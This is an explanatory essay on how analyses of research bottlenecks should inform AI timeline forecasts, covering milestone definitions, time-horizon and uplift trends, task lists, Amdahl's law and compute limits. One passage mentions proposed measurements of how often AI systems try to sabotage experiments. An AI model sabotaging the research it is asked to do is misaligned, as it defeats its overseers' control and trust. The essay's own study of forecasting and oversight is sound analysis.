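# How detailed research-bottleneck analysis should inform AI timeline forecasts

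## What is being forecast, and what is a research bottleneck?

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a defined milestone. Forecasters give a distribution because a single year would hide how unsure they are. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, the forecaster Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on AI fully automating the coding work of a leading AI company by mid-2027 and a 50% chance on its doing so by mid-2032. He left a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or longer. (The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.)

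Many of these milestones concern AI research itself, because AI that can do AI research would help build better AI, which could then do the research even faster. When AI will reach them depends partly on how quickly it is improving, which people can measure roughly. It also depends on whether the research has bottlenecks, which are steps or inputs that limit the overall pace however fast the other steps become. Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give bottleneck analysis relative to measured trends.

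### Why the milestone needs a definition

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every human occupation.

A vague milestone also makes a forecast impossible to check afterwards. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that phrase precisely enough for events to prove the prediction true or false before it could sensibly assign a probability, which was about 6%.

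The milestone used most often here is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simple definition, under which a company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a stricter one. An AI qualifies if a present-day company that let it use 5% of the company's computing power would work as fast with the AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

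An AI that writes nine tenths of a company's code could still fail this test, because the remaining tenth might be essential. The test also covers only coding, not choosing what to investigate, which is part of a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. That milestone is reached when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made it their main milestone in November 2026 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). What counts as a bottleneck depends on the milestone. Poor judgement about experiments rules out a Superhuman AI Researcher by definition, but delays an Automated Coder only indirectly, by slowing the research that leads to it.

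The dates are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it. The group had previously been unclear about this. Its supplementary documents implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The group chose the conditional version because it thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The November update keeps a similar condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

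So someone can give a forecast of 2027 in this form and still believe the milestone will arrive later. The blogger Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines become longer if companies or governments limit the pace of development. Such a forecast should account for bottlenecks like a shortage of chips, but not for an order to stop training.

### One research project, from idea to result

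Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns arithmetic faster when its training data puts easy sums before hard ones. She decides the idea is worth testing, and someone writes the code to sort the data and train the model. The team then trains two small models, one on sorted data and one on shuffled data, and waits for the results. The sorted model scores slightly higher, so the team has to work out whether the difference is a real effect, luck, or a bug in the sorting code. If they believe the result, somebody must decide whether to try the method on a large model, where a run costs far more and the effect may disappear.

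Suppose a research project takes ten days: one to choose the question, four to write the code, three to run the experiment, one to interpret the result and one to decide whether to scale up. An AI that writes code twenty times as fast would cut coding to a fifth of a day and the whole project to 6.2 days. Even an AI that writes code instantly would only cut the project to six days. Coding was the longest step at first, but once it is fast, the bottleneck is in the other steps.

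The bottleneck could be research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. For example, two researchers might each run ten experiments in a month, with one making a single useful finding and the other making four. Lifland assumed a similar ratio in August 2026, when he raised his median estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one to a factor of four in value per selected experiment. An AI that builds experiments quickly and well but has poor taste would run many that teach the team little.

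During the run, the limit may be experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory has for experiments. If the laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments at a time and its AI systems write code for a hundred, ninety have to wait. More chips would let the laboratory run those ninety, but they might not make any one run finish sooner, and the team may need the first result before it can design the second experiment. Forecasters call it a serial bottleneck when steps have to happen one after another like this.

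Interpretation is hard to automate for a different reason. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, describes "messy" tasks as those where the instructions are imprecise, the work depends on a lot of context, or success is difficult to measure. Deciding whether a small difference between two models is meaningful can involve all three. Even if everything else were automated, progress might go only as fast as people can do the messy tasks.

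The decision to scale up combines several of these limits because it requires taste and then a large block of computing power and time. The retraining that follows is also easy to overlook. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model of the period after the Automated Coder left out the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from a new algorithm. The project found that including this time made the modelled acceleration somewhat slower.

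Real research has many more than five steps, and researchers have drawn up much longer lists. But five are enough to show that "AI has become very good at coding" and "AI research has become very fast" are separate claims.

### What forecasters measure and extend

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to the level that represents the milestone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as a staple of AI forecasting in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) and says it works almost embarrassingly well. Epoch says the weakness is that people extend whatever is easy to measure, which may not be what they care about.

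Forecasters often extrapolate an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a time horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 16 hours after a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks.

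To get a date from the curve, the forecaster must also say which horizon corresponds to the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered in December 2025 whether an Automated Coder needs a one-month horizon at 80% success or a hundred-year one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the milestone comes about three and a half years later with the hundred-year requirement than with the one-month requirement.

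Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. At 2x, a ten-day job takes five days. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to prefer extrapolating coding uplift over time horizon, partly because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would bring. In the simplest version of their extrapolation, they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means the AI makes no difference.

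Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2x at the time, that its excess over 1x would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20x at the milestone. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The calculation is easy to follow, but the starting value and growth rate depend heavily on surveys in which employees rate their own productivity.

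Forecasters also have to ask what has sped up. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a basic calculation of what this might mean for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, output per researcher would be about 2.8 times as high. Research also needs computing power, which faster coding does not supply, so the overall pace would rise less, to about 1.8 times what it was. Kwa warns that colleagues disagree with his assumptions and that AI may write longer code for the same job. Still, all three figures can describe the same tools in the same company, and a forecaster who confuses them will get the date badly wrong.

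Effective compute combines two sources of progress in one measure by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. For example, twice the training compute with an algorithm three times as efficient counts as six times the effective compute. Forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to reach a given milestone. Effective compute is different from experiment compute, which is the computing power researchers have available for trying out ideas.

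### Three uses of a bottleneck analysis

A forecaster can use an analysis of which steps might stay slow to compute a date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this with a model in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as effective compute rises, and people concentrate on the tasks that remain. Human labour on those remaining tasks is the bottleneck by assumption. Given growth rates for computing power, staff and algorithmic efficiency, the model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. That date depends on the assumption about how quickly tasks become automatable.

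Alternatively, the analysis can adjust a date the forecaster got another way, usually from a trend. Lifland did this in December 2025. The model he had helped to build, which centred on the time-horizon trend, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and did not account for a possible shortage of training data. He arrived at the extra year and a half by judging how much these problems mattered, without a formula.

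The most modest use is as an aid to thinking. Epoch's proposal is a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A forecaster who sees a benchmark score jump can look up which of the tasks the benchmark covers and which it leaves untouched. She may then trust the trend less, or go and look for better data, but nothing in the list converts a rating into a number of months. (Epoch hopes that an improved version might one day yield a trend worth extrapolating, which would give the list a much larger role.)

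These uses carry different risks. In a model that computes the date, a wrong guess about one step can shift the whole forecast. Adjusting the date by hand limits the error, but outsiders have little way to tell whether eighteen months was the right adjustment or it should have been five years. If the analysis only informs the forecaster's thinking, she may identify a real bottleneck and still not change her date.

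Forecasters who fall back on the trend still need judgement. One criticism in the same METR note is that a single assumption in the AI Futures Model, about whether the growth of time horizons itself speeds up, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

People can also interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI's difficulty using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress might see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and therefore a bottleneck. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the software tools are at fault and that performance will improve rapidly once better ones exist. If forecasters base their dates on bottleneck analysis, disagreements like this one will directly affect the forecast.

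In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. All the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's update then judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. METR had also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data that might halt progress over the following twelve months, and had seen no evidence of major ones. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's understanding of those obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot easily determine whether major obstacles exist, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent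 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A forecaster who extends the recent trend can widen the distribution to reflect that uncertainty, but one who calculates the date from bottlenecks has to quantify each obstacle, including those METR could not assess with confidence.

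## How is AI research divided into steps?

A forecaster needs to list the obstacles to automating AI research before quantifying them. The list could cover the tasks researchers do, the inputs they use, the abilities AI still lacks, or the milestones AI would pass on the way to full automation. These lists overlap, since an AI that lacks research taste will also do badly at tasks like choosing experiments. But each leaves something out, and two forecasters who agree about what AI can do today may forecast different dates because they divided the problem differently.

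### Tasks in the research workflow

The most obvious method is to follow a project from start to finish, as in the ten-day example above. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages: finding and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. This division roughly follows David Owen of Epoch AI, who interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024 about the tasks in their work and when AI might be able to do them.

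Four stages are too few for a forecast. Designing an experiment, for example, includes both debugging code and collecting data, and AI may become good at one long before the other. Economists who study automation usually use much smaller tasks from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs. But its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything a researcher does.

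Epoch AI's task list, from June 2026, is meant to be an O\*NET for AI research alone. Its authors, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, drew it up from earlier literature and brainstorming. They sorted the tasks into six categories, which correspond to parts of the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and deploying finished systems. It has three subcategories: monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service to users reliable. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on track. Each subcategory then contains individual tasks, which the authors rate as follows:

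| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
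| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The analysis splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Suppose AI could soon spot a failing training run, but for years people would still have to decide whether to restart it. A single entry for "handle failing runs" would need a middling rating, which would hide that automation was nearly complete for spotting failures and had barely begun for deciding on restarts. Separate entries would show that the restart decision is the bottleneck.

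This is a sensible rule for a forecaster, but applying it already requires a forecast. If the authors wrongly expect AI to master two parts of a task at about the same time, they will leave the parts together and may miss a bottleneck. They also considered organising the list by stage of model development, such as pre-training and post-training, but decided against it partly because tasks like writing experiment code would then appear several times.

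The authors call their ratings quite subjective and ask AI researchers to correct them. They also acknowledge that the listed tasks reflect how people work now, and that some might disappear. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems may have other ways to share theirs. A low rating for memo-writing would then wrongly suggest a bottleneck. New tasks may also appear, such as checking long logs of what AI systems have done. In a footnote, the authors add that future AI might make progress in ways that do not resemble today's research at all, in which case their list would miss most of what mattered.

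### What "70% of tasks automated" means

With a task list and ratings, it is tempting to report the share of tasks that AI has automated and extend that share towards 100%. The difficulty is that the share depends on how the tasks are split and how much each one counts. Suppose a laboratory's AI writes all the code and prepares all the reports, while people do everything else:

| Broad task | Narrower tasks | Share of working hours before AI | Who does it now |
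|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Write experiment code; write tests; fix bugs; convert data | 35% | AI |
| Report the results | Draw charts; draft a summary; make slides | 15% | AI |
| Choose the question | Choose the question | 15% | People |
| Interpret the result | Interpret the result | 25% | People |
| Decide whether to scale up | Decide whether to scale up | 10% | People |

AI does seven of the ten narrower tasks, so the laboratory could say it has automated 70% of its research tasks. But AI does only two of the five broad tasks, or 40%, and those two used to take 50% of working hours. Someone could split "interpret the result" into checking for bugs, ruling out luck and judging whether the effect matters. AI would then do seven of twelve tasks, and the figure would drop from 70% to 58% even though nothing in the laboratory had changed.

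Weighting tasks by hours is better than simply counting them because hours at least measure how much work each task involves. Forecasters also need hours to apply Amdahl's law, the standard formula for how much an unimproved step limits the overall speed-up. However, the hours must come from before AI took over any of the tasks. People in this laboratory now spend all their time on the three remaining tasks, so a survey of their current hours would suggest that AI has automated nothing.

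Epoch's splitting rule determines when to divide a task but not how much each piece should count, so it does not solve this problem. Epoch also tried to divide tasks involving taste more finely, because people disagree about them. This makes the disagreement easier to follow, but it gives taste extra weight in a simple count of tasks.

The share of AI research that is automated also depends on what counts as automated. Anthropic has applied Epoch's scale to its own research. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, 26% of the work was at level 4 in August 2026, but more than 90% was at level 3 or above. If the task list, weights and threshold stay the same, a rising share is evidence of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about when the share will reach 100%, because the last few tasks may be far harder than the earlier ones.

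### Labour, compute and data

A forecaster can instead ask how much labour, computing power and data AI research needs, and how quickly the supply of each will grow. Counting these quantities is easier than rating tasks. For example, the essay *Situational Awareness* projects effective compute five years ahead, to the level of an automated AI researcher. Epoch's authors object that people can only judge on "vibes" how much effective compute that level requires.

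Some AI researchers regard inputs such as compute and data as possible bottlenecks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some participants thought engineers could overcome the compute limit by scaling up, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher thought human time was the main constraint, but that this constraint would disappear once AI could reliably evaluate its own answers.

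These counts are weak evidence about which input matters most. The team invited 182 people, chosen through publications, workshops and personal recommendations, and only 25 agreed to take part. The first author alone devised the categories for sorting their answers. A participant who did not mention data may not have thought of it in a short interview.

Dividing research by inputs leaves out differences between kinds of labour. A model that treats labour as a single quantity cannot represent an AI that is excellent at coding but poor at choosing experiments. In the interviews, fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre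 and a few are extremely valuable, while AI tends to learn what is typical.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that would give forecasters better data on both tasks and inputs. Four concern only oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The other ten could help show how far automation has gone:

| Measurement | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Benchmarks leave out unclear goals, long projects and coordination |
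| Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | The result depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | AI may not be the cause of the improvement |
| Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | People may overestimate or underestimate the benefit |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Researchers may understate it to protect their reputations |
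| How researchers spend their time, as recorded by software | Time use also changes when company priorities change |
| Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Share of compute that goes to each activity | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change the shares |
| Compute costs as a share of research spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also change the share |
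| Actions AI may take without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Compute's share of spending can rise with or without automation. If a company spends $600 million on compute for research and $400 million on everything else, the share is 60%. It would rise to 75% if AI replaced half of that other spending, but also if the price of compute doubled and the company automated nothing. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measurements together. Automation would be a more likely explanation if researchers were also spending less time on coding and the company's own AI agents were using more of its compute.

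Even good measurements of automation could miss the change that matters most to a forecaster. Chan and colleagues warn that AI might do nearly all research tasks while people still provide the overall direction. Measured automation would then be high, but progress might not have accelerated much. If AI later took over setting the direction, progress could speed up dramatically while most of the measurements barely changed. The number of researchers might even rise before then, because human work becomes more valuable when it is the only thing limiting progress.

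### Missing capabilities

A forecaster can list what AI still cannot do and estimate when it will learn each thing, instead of listing what researchers do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. It uses ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in test results.

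On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights. An AI that cannot retain anything between sessions can still earn points for speed, and would score 90% with perfect marks elsewhere. Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent.

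In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the same list to forecast a date. (Adam Khoja also helped write the definition.) For each of the seven areas where the models lost many points, they ask whether it needs ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

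They thought ordinary work would close most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. At that pace, scores would reach the human average about ten months later. Their case is weaker for intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. They still expected ordinary engineering to bring improvement, because general progress tends to help with many abilities at once. They thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, and they doubted it would take a paradigm shift.

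Khoja then estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in these figures. The list of gaps explains why Khoja thinks the remaining work is manageable, but the dates are his overall judgement. The essay does not calculate them from the gaps, and Khoja and Hiscott do not estimate how long a standard breakthrough takes or how likely a breakthrough in memory is in any given year.

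A calculation would also have to account for how the gaps are related. Suppose each of the seven areas had a 90% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028. The chance that all seven would be good enough by then would be about 48% (0.9⁷) if the areas were independent, but could be as high as 90% if they all depended on the same general progress.

The 95% threshold reduces the weighting problem. A model that scores above 95% has lost fewer than five points in total, so it must have earned more than half the points for every ability, including memory. But some missing points are harder to gain than others, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that 57% of the work was done.

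A bigger limitation for forecasting AI research is that the list describes a different milestone. An AI could become an Automated Coder without understanding speech, yet auditory processing counts for a tenth of the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency, which an AI would need to run a long research project without constant prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation.

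### Successive milestones

A forecaster can also list the stages AI would pass through and estimate the time between them. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 17 of whom described a similar path, which the team divides into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers, who still have to oversee it. It then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and eventually carries out whole research cycles by itself.

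These stages may be hard to tell apart in practice. One company researcher associated the early stage with tools that made coding five times as fast, and the collaborative stage with tools that made it three to five times as fast, so the speedup alone would not show which stage a company had reached. Another participant expected the change to be gradual, with no sharp point at which AI starts to automate research.

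More specific milestones are easier to recognise. Participants suggested an AI that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, or one that trains a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself. A PhD student proposed testing ideas as well as coding by having an AI invent a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a large model.

Some milestones can be dated by extrapolating a trend. One company researcher assumed that the time horizon at 50% success would double every four months, and guessed that reaching 40 hours would take about five more doublings. At that rate, the horizon would reach 40 hours in about 20 months, or roughly spring 2027. This estimate doesn't date the ability to do research.

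Participants disagreed most about whether the path to the final stage is already clear. Those at frontier companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought AI would need conceptual breakthroughs. If the academics are right, the time AI took to pass the earlier stages is a poor guide to how long the last one will take. The company researchers have seen recent progress more closely. But some participants pointed out that people who already believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

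## How much does one slow step hold back the whole?

In the ten-day research project described earlier, instant coding saved only four days, so the project ran about 1.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speed-up for any such case. Applied to AI research, it implies a limit on how far automation can speed up progress while people still do some of the work. But the formula doesn't account for plentiful AI work, which could partly make up for scarce human work, or for computing power, which much faster researchers might run short of.

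### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI speeds up a share f of it by a factor s. The part that AI leaves alone still takes 1 − f. The other part used to take f and now takes f/s. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the old time, a speed-up of about 5.3x. However fast AI does its share, the other 10% of the work still takes 0.1 of the old time, so the speed-up can never exceed 10x.

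| Share of the work sped up (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.9 | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 0.99 | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

A laboratory at 5.3x could reach 9.2x by making its AI another ten times faster, or by extending the AI to 99% of the work at the same speed. Further increases in AI speed would then add almost nothing in the first case but could let the laboratory approach 100x in the second, because the overall limit depends only on how much of the work AI cannot yet do.

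### When plentiful work makes up for scarce work

Amdahl's law treats the amount of each kind of work as fixed. In practice, researchers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for more of it. They might test three versions of an idea instead of one, or build tools that make the results easier to interpret. The extra code makes up for some of the shortage of human judgement.

Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity function:

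research output = (average of x^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here x is the output of each task, and θ is a negative number that sets how well plentiful work can replace scarce work. As θ falls towards minus infinity, research output comes to depend only on the scarcest task. The closer θ is to zero, the more extra work on the other tasks helps.

Suppose a laboratory spreads its people evenly over all its tasks, and AI then takes over 90% of the tasks and does practically unlimited amounts of each. The people move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks has ten times as many people and ten times the output. This is the 10x from Amdahl's law. With θ = −2, the abundance of AI work multiplies research output by a further 0.1^(−1/2), or about 3.2, for a total of about 32x.

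| Substitution parameter θ | Freed people do nothing | Freed people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Towards minus infinity | 1x | 10x |
| −2 | 3.2x | 32x |
| −1 | 10x | 100x |

The same degree of automation can therefore speed up research by 10x or by 100x, depending on a number that nobody has measured for AI research.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a function of this kind to model research in any field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the most progress per dollar. "Machines" include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings as well as AI. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, and in his examples machines start with a third of the spending.

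If those machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by only 2.25x. If AI did only half of those tasks and the other machines didn't improve, the speedup would be 1.44x. Much larger gains require AI to take over human tasks as well. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks would allow at most a 4x speedup, and automating 90% would allow at most 225x. Reaching 10x would require automating about half of the human tasks.

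Automating more tasks also has a limited effect on its own. In another of Jones's examples, machines start with half of the tasks and take over the rest, but their average productivity stays the same. Progress speeds up by only 2.25x, even though no human bottleneck remains.

(Jones describes Amdahl's law as the case where θ = −1, because the law takes a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. That matches the 10x in the bottom row of the table. His own figures are higher than Amdahl's because his laboratory can also move its money to the tasks that are holding it back.)

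The evidence for θ = −1 is indirect. Jones cites a 2019 study he co-authored, which estimated the parameter for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. But the study measured the effect of differences between people on a team, not between machines. Jones also points out that a computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that speeding up one narrow task achieves little, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most of the tasks. Jones expects enormous gains from such AI in fields like software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

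### Experiment compute

AI research is only partly like software design, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If, for example, research output varies as labour to the power 0.25 when experiment compute is fixed, ten times the labour would give only about 1.8 times the output (10^0.25). Doubling output would take 16 times the labour.

The exponent of 0.25 is an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge it, showing that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the exponent for each input equals that input's share of spending. So 0.25 would suit a company that spends a quarter of its research budget on labour. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With an exponent of one third, ten times the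 labour would give about 2.2 times the output.

This rule works for small changes, but automation could bring a very large one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

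If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million AI researchers, its labour would increase 10,000-fold. With an exponent of 0.25 on labour, its research output would rise only tenfold. The chips that run the AI researchers would also be unavailable for experiments.

Even so, output that grows as a power of labour has no upper limit, though it would have one if labour were a worse substitute for compute. Jones gives the example of two equally important inputs combined by a harmonic mean, where an unlimited supply of one can at most double the output.

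Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute from what happens when their relative prices change. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, although this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

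Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that AI could not cause an explosive acceleration through better software alone if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so.

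### Software progress when ideas get harder to find

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. If AI helps to build better AI, which then does more research, the speed-up could grow over time. But progress may also become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Chan and colleagues represent both effects with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

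Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour, including labour done by AI. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. With λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth rate that the same amount of labour produces.

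Once AI does all the research, better software also means more labour. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. Forecasters call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r.

If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty, and each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, progress slows. For example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

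Chan and colleagues use estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would then be ten times as fast as it is today, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

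These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The average λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress, but Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Knowing r is not enough to set a date, because if λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

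The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to better software in these estimates may have depended on more compute, in which case r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Suppose that in the previous example, labour and experiment compute grew together, and labour accounted for only a quarter of their combined effect. Then the exponent λ falls from 1.40 to 0.35, r falls to about 0.35, and progress slows instead of accelerating. With these figures, labour would need to account for more than about 72% of the effect for acceleration to continue.

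Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

The equation also applies only after full automation, so it leaves out the human bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and nothing could substitute for that work, effective labour could never exceed ten times its original level. Research would jump to a faster pace and then slow down as ideas became harder to find. Jones similarly expects a surge in AI capabilities to speed up many kinds of progress more at first than in the long run.

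Chan and colleagues think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosive acceleration if automation advances quickly enough. They base this on a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and others about automating both software and hardware research. They acknowledge having no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks will slow progress.

Training time may also limit progress, since the longest runs now take three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast, the field would advance as much during a three-month run as it does in two and a half years at today's pace. Companies might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues do not know how much this would help.

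### Is the feedback strong enough already?

Companies have not yet automated all of their research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether partial automation could already produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without more staff or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the elasticities around the loop multiply to more than 1, so one very weak link can prevent it even if the others are strong.

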